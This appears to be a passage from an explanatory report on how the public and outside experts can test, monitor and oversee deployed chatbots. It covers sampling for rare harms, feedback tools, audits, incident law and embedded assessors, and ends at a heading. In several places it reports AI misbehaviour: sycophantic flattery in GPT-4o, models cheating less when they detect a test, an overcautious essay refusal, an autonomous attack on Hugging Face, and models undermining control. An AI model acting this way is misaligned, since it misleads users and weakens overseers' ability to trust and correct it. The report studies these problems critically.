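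Developers can quickly edit a system prompt to fix a problem, but a quick edit can also introduce one. Chan gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after a change to its system prompt. A safety test in June would have evaluated Grok with a different prompt. One remedy he discusses is hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running the model produces a cryptographic proof that the prompt in use matches the published one. This might slow the system down, and it would provide no information about the other components.

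Companies also change the model itself while keeping its name. In its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI notes that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. Ahmed and colleagues cite audits showing that providers may serve quantized models, which store their numbers less precisely to save money, without telling customers. Most such changes are probably harmless, but a customer who approved the original model has no way to know whether they are.

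Memory and personalization cause a different problem, because there may no longer be one version to approve. An auditor with a new account tests a chatbot that has no information about its user, while someone who has confided in it for two years may get quite different answers to the same question. The Model Spec is meant to limit this by letting the chatbot adapt its tone without being asked, but truthfulness and objectivity are supposed to change only on explicit instruction. Testing whether a chatbot follows this rule would require accounts with long, realistic histories.

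Even one long conversation can change a model's behavior. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models against a code of conduct that they wrote with advice from psychologists. Among other things, the code forbids unsolicited flattery and requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person. The researchers also collected 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. Models broke the code more often in these conversations than when replying to opening messages. Some increase is unsurprising because the researchers chose conversations in which ChatGPT had already failed, but the result shows that a test that stops after one reply can miss the problem.

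Giving a model new tools can make an earlier public decision out of date. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the organizers discarded the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. A model with access to an email account can report illegal activity, so the question becomes urgent even if the specification hasn't changed. A new tool is therefore a good reason to consult the public again.

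### Private use and absent victims

Most chatbot conversations involve only one person, who may not notice when the chatbot causes harm. Chan observes that a user might not recognize manipulation. A user who gets confident but wrong advice about a tax form may not discover the error until a year later, if at all.

People outside the conversation know even less. Suppose a landlord pastes ten rental applications into a chatbot and asks for the three most reliable tenants. The chatbot misreads a gap in one applicant's work history, and the landlord politely rejects her. To complain about the error, she would need to know that he used an AI system, which one, what he asked and what it answered, but she knows none of this. The landlord is satisfied with the result and has no reason to report anything, so the conversation looks successful in the company's records.

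The Snohomish County assembly recommended that its government tell people when an AI system has played a part in a decision. A similar notice would give the applicant somewhere to start, but it wouldn't show her that the decision was wrong. Some errors become visible only when someone compares many cases. A single rejection by a hiring filter looks unremarkable, but an employer's records might show that the filter rejects people with career gaps twice as often as similar applicants without them. The employer can make that comparison for its own filter, but nobody can easily make it for thousands of landlords who each use a general chatbot in their own way.

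The company would find more of these cases if it monitored more closely, but this would reduce the privacy of the users whose conversations it examines. Automated checks that report only totals intrude less than staff reading chats, but they can count only the problems that someone has set them up to detect.

### Rare harms and small samples

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. With a million conversations a day, that is about ten dangerous answers daily. If each conversation carries the same small risk *p*, an auditor who reads *n* of them at random has this chance of seeing at least one:

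P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in an average of 1 in 100,000 outputs, an auditor who reads 10,000 randomly chosen outputs has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one failure. The auditor will probably find nothing and report that the system seems safe.

| Rate of harmful answers | Harmful answers per day, in a million conversations | Chance of seeing one in a sample of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
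|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.5% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% | About 3,000,000 |

A clean sample does rule out the more common harms. If the auditor finds no harmful answers in 10,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. That still allows about 300 harmful answers a day. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every harmful answer, which is optimistic for harms like the misread rental application.

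Knowing where to look helps auditors far more than reading faster. Suppose all ten dangerous answers in the day's million conversations concern one medicine, which comes up in 1,000 of those conversations. An auditor who reads those 1,000 will find all ten. But someone first has to suspect the medicine, and patients who take it are more likely to suspect it than an engineer is. This is one of the better practical arguments for involving affected people after release as well as before.

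OpenAI uses a method called Deployment Simulation to estimate problems before a release. The new model writes the next reply to the openings of real past conversations, and automated graders check the replies. According to the company's own comparison, the method covers risks above a certain frequency in current use, but extremely rare behavior still needs targeted tests. The conversations also come from existing users, so the method can't represent people who will start using the product because of a new feature.

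Average scores also hide rare failures. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can do well overall while failing badly when values conflict, when the people affected disagree, or when it lacks the information to answer responsibly. The researchers wrote 91 prompts that present these difficulties and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly, for instance by asking whether a user had authorization before helping with a security task. The set is small and artificial, and the researchers present it as a demonstration. A developer could respond by reporting a model's scores in its worst categories next to its average.

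### When users reward flattery

Users' reactions are the one source of evidence companies have that covers a huge number of conversations. In April 2025, those reactions helped cause a problem that they might have been expected to reveal.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. It described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 29) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2).

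The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training rewards the total:

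reward = main score + w × approval score

If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.86 and the flattering answer scores 0.68. If *w* is 1, the honest answer scores 1.1 and the flattering answer scores 1.4. The ranking reverses when *w* passes 0.5, even though the users and the answers are the same.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when test and user results look good. OpenAI already had a sound rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec.

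Thumbs-up data is, in a sense, public input on a vast scale, but it records only whether a person liked one answer when they read it. The same person, asked whether a chatbot should praise a bad plan to someone about to invest their savings, would probably say no. Edelman and colleagues' distinction between what people choose and what they value is hard to dismiss here, because the company had abundant data on what users chose and very little on what they valued.

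Unsolicited flattery is still a problem in AI models. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models, some released as recently as September 2026, and found that replies broke the rule against it in 54% of the relevant checks. The test used only messages that had provoked a violation from at least one older model, so flattery is less common in ordinary use. Models also differ widely. xAI's Grok 3 broke the code as a whole in 67% of checks, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, did so in 14%. This suggests that a developer can substantially reduce such violations.

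### Models that recognize tests

Testing before release is useful only if a model behaves the same way afterwards. Models' output now often includes remarks that a situation looks like a test, and models may behave better when they detect signs that someone is watching.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks, decide what to do when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For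 example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in a real job.

A much smaller experiment suggests the opposite. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the work very tentative, and this result comes from a single task.

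The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The added line told Fable 5.2 that someone was measuring its behavior, which strongly hints at the test's purpose, and Hsu and Arnesen also found that purpose matters. Either way, a test score can be wrong in both directions, so a developer could reject a safe model as easily as approve an unsafe one.

More realistic tests should help. According to OpenAI, models seem much less likely to recognize a test built from real conversations. But the company usually cannot share its users' conversations for privacy reasons, so outside assessors find it harder to build such tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior, and acknowledges that each has limits. Monitoring may also be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*,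 a December 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Public values change too

A system that the public once wanted can become unacceptable without changing, because people change their minds. The Tumbler Ridge shooting changed the main complaint about OpenAI's police referrals from too much scanning of chats to too little reporting. The critics were not necessarily the same people, but a public consultation in autumn 2025 could easily have recommended a narrower rule for referrals than one held the following spring.

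All the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers think this conflicts with the Model Spec's promise to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion, since vaccines have become politically controversial. Controversy doesn't change the medical evidence, and a chatbot shouldn't adjust its factual claims to match public opinion. But whether it should write a one-sided essay on request is a question of value, and people's answers may well change as the subject becomes more heated.

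Asking the public again at regular intervals is the obvious remedy, but it shouldn't mean rewriting a rule after every shocking event. Opinion immediately after a shooting may be as poor a guide as opinion before anyone had thought about the risk. Putting the same questions to similar panels a few months apart would help separate a lasting change from a brief reaction.

### The Collingridge dilemma

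In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects any new technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem.

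AI companies usually respond by releasing systems in stages and keeping the ability to reverse a release. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. It releases a model, learns from how people use it, and revises both the model and the rules. In principle this avoids the dilemma, because evidence arrives while change is still easy. The approach suits software better than roads or power stations. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and a car maker could not withdraw a faulty engine that quickly.

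But the same episode shows that a stage helps only if the company measures the right things during it, since the results of the small trial favored the release. A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. If 1% of a million daily conversations go to a new model for a week, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only a 50% chance of occurring during that week, and someone would still have to notice it.

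Some effects of AI systems can't appear in a small or short trial. If a hiring filter wrongly rejects an applicant, that person can apply elsewhere when only one employer in a hundred uses it, but may be kept out of work when nearly every employer does. Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot takes months to develop, which is longer than most trials last.

Withdrawing a released model can also be hard, even when it is technically simple. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users were attached to the old model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has even less control because it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

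Staged release therefore works for harms that appear quickly, that someone is measuring, and that stop when the company restores the old version. For slower harms, people have to preserve the ability to reverse a release before they know whether they will need it. The company should also not decide alone when to stop, since it bears the cost of stopping and often little of the harm. A public agency could set in advance the conditions for suspending a system and name the person who must act on them. The agency also needs a working alternative to the system. A welfare office that tries a screening tool on a one-year contract can end the trial if claimants are suffering, provided it keeps enough caseworkers to work without the tool. If it has already dismissed them, it will look for reasons to renew the contract.

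## How people outside the company can detect and report problems

Someone with the power to suspend a harmful system can use it only if they learn of the harm. Users, claimants, journalists and researchers outside the company are often the first to notice a problem. How much a reporting channel helps them depends on what they can see, who has to answer them, and who can order a change. The table compares the main channels on these three points.

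| Channel | What the person reporting can see | Who must answer | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Their own conversations | Nobody | The company |
| User or community audit | Outputs they collect themselves | Nobody | The company |
| Public incident database | Harm they suffered or read about | The editors, who decide whether to list it | Nobody |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Whatever they have found out | A national authority, which must take the complaint into account | The authority |
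| Report under California's SB 53 | Whatever they have found out | Nobody; a state office may review it | Nobody, though a court can impose fines |
| Expert assessors inside a company | The internal models and records the company opens to them | The company | The company |

### Feedback buttons

A thumbs-down shows a company that someone disliked an answer, but not whether the answer was false, offensive or too long. Ratings can also mislead, as when they helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied how to collect more useful feedback. Academic researchers and the shopping site eBay collaborated on the project.

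The researchers first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three feedback tools on 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find. Finally, the researchers built a prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it. Each participant imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it.

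Participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to report an unhelpful answer. Some of those with a more serious problem looked for another way to report it, because they saw the buttons as a simple vote. Even when a feature produced a single item, participants disagreed about whether they were rating that item or the whole feature.

The forms that the buttons opened had problems too. Their lists of possible complaints always covered quality, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Some used jargon such as "overactive refusal". In the prototype, participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, and they doubted they could recognize a breach of copyright or privacy law. Most of the existing products didn't explain who would read the feedback or what would happen next, and users usually couldn't look up what they had sent.

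Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and adding a short list of common problems, an optional text box, and a separate "Report a problem" link for anything serious. The list lets a company send each complaint to the right team, and the text box lets users explain what went wrong. They also suggest merging categories that people confuse, such as offensive and biased content. This makes the form easier to use, but the company then has to read the comments to count complaints about discrimination separately from complaints about bad language.

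The study had only 13 testers, all eBay users aged 36 to 70, and they reacted to invented problems. It didn't test whether better forms lead a company to fix more problems. Some participants doubted that anyone would read their comments.

### Audits by users and communities

An auditor who can't look inside a system can still feed it many inputs and study the outputs. Experts do most of this work, and they test for the problems they think of. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that expert audits often miss serious problems that ordinary users quickly notice, sometimes because the experts lack the relevant cultural knowledge. In 2020, for example, Twitter users posted test images in which the site's automatic cropping tool kept white faces and cut out Black ones. The company's own tests found a smaller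 bias in the same direction, and in 2021 it stopped cropping most photos automatically. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), other audits by users have led large technology companies to change or abandon an algorithm.

The Twitter users could test their suspicion with a few photos. Many biases show up only across thousands of outputs, which nobody has time to label by hand. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to solve this problem for software that scores online comments for toxicity:

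1. A participant rates a small sample of comments.
2. The tool predicts how that person would rate all the other comments, based on the ratings of people with similar opinions.
3. It shows the topics on which those predictions differ most from the software's scores.
4. The participant looks through examples, decides whether there is a pattern, and writes a report with the evidence.

Seventeen people without technical training used the tool to audit Perspective API, which many websites use to moderate comments. They found problems that experts had already identified as well as some that had received little attention. Perspective API missed veiled hate, for example, and penalized slurs that marginalized groups have reclaimed. The tool's predictions are probably least reliable for people whose opinions few earlier raters shared, and those people may be the most likely to notice something new.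 Participants therefore need to check the examples themselves before relying on a pattern.

A chatbot is harder to audit this way, because whether an answer is good depends on what the user was trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that lets users submit a link to a conversation, describe its purpose and how it went, and rate it from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports on ChatGPT, of which 194 were usable. The average rating was 4.19, yet 23.1% of the tasks failed by the students' own accounts. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, so a company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest may mistake users who are stuck for interested ones.

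The students chose which conversations to submit, so the trial doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails in general. The researchers also told them not to send anything private, which excludes many of the most serious harms from the reports. A student who believed a wrong answer would have reported it as a success. The extension's main advantage is that a community can rewrite its questions. A claimants' union could ask members whether a chatbot's advice about benefits matched the decision they later received, which would catch some errors that users miss at the time.

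Companies that want users to audit their systems often hire people through online crowdwork platforms. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes auditing tools designed with educators in Hawai'i, warns that this may not give the most useful results. A crowdworker in Ohio, for example, is unlikely to notice that a lesson plan misrepresents Hawaiian history. The Eticas Foundation objects more generally that end-user audits shift the work onto individuals, who may not have the technical knowledge to investigate a system and build a case. This objection is strongest for people acting alone, since an organization with the funding to pay auditors and give them tools can avoid most of the problem.

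Communities can also write the tests themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 constitution experiment, runs a public platform for this called Weval. A group writes questions and the criteria a good answer should meet. The platform puts the questions to many models, a language model grades the answers, and anyone can read the results. A tenants' association could write 20 questions about eviction notices, with criteria from its lawyers, and run them again whenever a company updates its model.

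Published tests scored by a grading model make it much easier to spot a company's unannounced changes. But the grading model may misapply a criterion, and developers can train their models to do well on published questions. The tests also examine a model without the memories and tools it has in a real product. As with other audits, the company can ignore the result.

### Incident reports and flaw disclosure

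An incident report records harm or near-harm from a system in use, while a flaw report describes a weakness that could cause harm, whether or not it already has. In 2023, for example, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and gave the company 90 days to respond before publishing. Such deadlines are customary in computer security because early publication might help attackers, but an unlimited delay would let a company leave the flaw in place.

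A useful report contains enough detail for a stranger to check it. It includes the product and version, the date, what the person did, what the system did, and who was or could be harmed. Chatbots give different answers to the same question, so the report should also include how often the problem occurred, such as in three out of 20 attempts. Someone affected by a decision, such as a rejected job application, usually knows only the date and the outcome, so a reporting form that requires the version number will exclude these people, who have the most to report.

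In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for flaw reports. They also proposed that companies promise not to ban or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, since terms of service often forbid such tests. A coordinating center would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. The training-data flaw shows why such a center could help, because other companies build their models in similar ways.

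Anyone who collects reports has to deal with duplicates and false ones. The AI Incident Database groups all the news stories about one event into a single incident. Its editors review each submission and describe the companies and victims involved as "alleged", since they can't investigate every case. A company can save work by merging duplicates among its own reports, but it should record how many people reported the problem and whether they did so independently. Reports from ten people who describe the same error in different words over a month are better evidence than a hundred identical messages sent in an hour, which may come from one campaign.

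Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 incidents in the database for 2025, compared with 233 for 2024. These figures are a poor guide to how much harm AI causes. Most entries start with news coverage, so famous companies, English-speaking countries and dramatic events are overrepresented. The total can also rise while harm falls. For example, if the number of people harmed fell from 1,000 one year to 700 the next, but the share of cases journalists reported rose from 10% to 20%, the number of new entries would rise from 100 to 140.

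The database is better suited to showing that a type of failure has happened and how it happened. It includes the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which made the news, but it would miss the rental applicant whose work history a chatbot misread.

### Complaints and reports under the law

The European Union's AI Act lets public authorities demand information and order changes. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or decides who receives welfare. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The table shows the provisions that matter most for detecting and reporting problems with the first group.

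| Provision | What it requires | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private ones identify whom it could harm and plan how to handle complaints | December 2027 |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Providers collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime | In practice, December 2027 |
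| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers tell a national authority within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases, such as 10 days after a death | In practice, December 2027 |
| Complaints (Article 85) | Anyone who has grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority | August 2026 |
| Explanations (Article 86) | A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the system's user, such as an employer, what part the system played | In practice, December 2027 |

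The articles on monitoring, incidents and explanations formally took effect in August 2026. But they cover high-risk systems, so they will do little until the rules that define those systems apply.

The right to complain is the broadest of these. People don't have to be users or victims to complain, and they can already do so about practices that the Act bans outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act doesn't guarantee an investigation or a decision. The authority can order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, which no feedback form or private audit can do.

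An explanation would help a job applicant find grounds for a complaint, since the employer would have to describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rental applicant would get much less help, because choosing tenants for a private landlord is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In the impact assessment, the organization has to identify the groups its system could harm, but the binding text doesn't require it to consult them. The Act's introductory recitals only suggest involving the groups' representatives where appropriate.

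Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Since August 2025, their developers have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The legal definition of a serious incident includes deaths that a system indirectly caused and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

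California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include cases where someone is injured because a developer lost control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe.

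The office must also provide a way for members of the public to report these incidents. A report gives the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies. The office has to review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional.

Members of the public will rarely have anything to report that qualifies. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would almost certainly not qualify. A model that deceives its developer would, but that usually happens inside the company, where only employees can see it. The law protects some of those employees from retaliation if they report a danger, which may be more useful than the public form. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives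 no agency the power to withdraw a model. Developers' incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027.

### Expert assessors inside the companies

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing an auditor. Outsiders may not get the data they need, while a company's own auditors have a conflict of interest. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to avoid this trade-off by letting outside experts work inside their companies. The plans followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attack greatly increased public concern about loss of control.

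In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The six team members have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

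OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but the program that the company announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is more limited. The four participating organizations are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

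Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team embedded at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that no one on the team can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the team can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program, which is voluntary for OpenAI, but considers it well short of what Altman promised.

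One reason to let such experts act on the public's behalf is that they can see things the public cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Users, community auditors and people who run incident databases cannot observe these things, and few people could interpret the records if they had them.

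Experts with this access have already disagreed with a company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider without the private data could hardly have made that criticism with confidence.

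The first objection to outside assessors is that they may not be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small for the job and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, and its public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence. But a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement, so assessors who want to keep their access have a reason to be tactful.

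Outsiders also have trouble checking the assessors' work. For the review of the July models, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than it had under the October terms. METR could reveal that material had been deleted and whether its findings depended on it. In November, the chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the deletions in a related METR report, which found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not share the full report even with the committee, because the deleted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

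Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on experts' private judgment. A financial auditor compares accounts with established standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Experts therefore have to use their judgment, and other researchers need the evidence to challenge their conclusions. Publishing everything would expose some real secrets, so deciding what to publish is partly a decision about how much commercial harm a company should accept for the sake of public scrutiny, and at present the company makes that decision.

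The assessors also address different questions from those many affected people would ask. Transluce is examining tests for deception, and Apollo Research is looking for attempts to undermine control. Neither assignment covers when OpenAI should call the police or what a chatbot should tell a teenager. Even on their own subjects, the assessors can estimate a risk but can't settle whether the public should bear it. Transluce accepts that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

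Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Those examiners work for a public agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send them away. Legislators could give AI assessors similar backing by guaranteeing their access in law, having a public agency choose them, and letting a parliamentary committee read their full reports in confidence.

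## When public input changes the decision

How much the public's views count depends on what the decision-maker is required to do with them. Assessors working inside a company can learn a great deal about it, and a citizens' assembly can write careful recommendations, but in both cases someone else decides what to do next.

### Being heard, getting an answer and holding a veto

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programs, ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials hold meetings to win people over or to cure them of their objections. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because people may speak, and a few may get a seat on a committee, but officials can ignore or outvote them. Only the top three rungs,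 partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a real share in the decision.

Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI, called Democracy Levels, in 2024. It runs from 0, where an organization's leaders decide alone, to 5. At low levels a public process informs the leaders' decision, and at higher levels the results bind them. At the highest levels the public also controls which questions come up. The Snohomish County assembly lacked that control, so even a binding vote would not have let its members reject AI altogether.

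Organizations can consult people without responding to their views, and even a careful response doesn't necessarily give people the power to stop an AI system. For example, OpenAI published the popular proposals it had rejected and gave its reasons, but the participants had no veto. Critics use the term "participation-washing" for presenting consultation as if it gave people a share in the decision.

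### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare screening system shows how much these powers can differ. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their account.

When someone in Amsterdam applied for benefits, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to choose more accurately which applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. They also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government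 had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The software only gave advice, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. One employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it, and a third would decide.

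In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. Its members considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. They also thought it disproportionate to process every applicant's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, also records a complaint that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

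The city responded by using fewer variables and dropping age, but continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the council would never have supported Smart Check because feelings about the benefits system were too strong. He may be right, but the council objected to screening applicants by algorithm at all, and removing variables could not address that objection. The elected city council was even less involved. It learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, said it was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

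### What the bias tests found

The city defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups. In May 2022 its first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of people with Western ones. To correct this, the developers retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made real errors and more weight to those in which Western applicants had. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing software.

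| Who chose the applications | Whom they wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The pilot ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and a human also reviewed them. Accounts of the results conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model flagged more people than intended, was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny, and was biased in a new direction. The city's research platform reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance deserves more weight because they had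 the underlying data, while the city's page gives no figures.

The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring bias. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 5% of each group on average. The expected result would be 40 men and 40 women wrongly flagged, but the two counts would differ by ten or more in over a quarter of such pilots by chance alone. A result of 35 to 45 would make one group look almost 30% more likely to be wrongly investigated. A pilot this size can therefore give reason to suspect bias without showing whether the model is biased.

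### Why the city stopped

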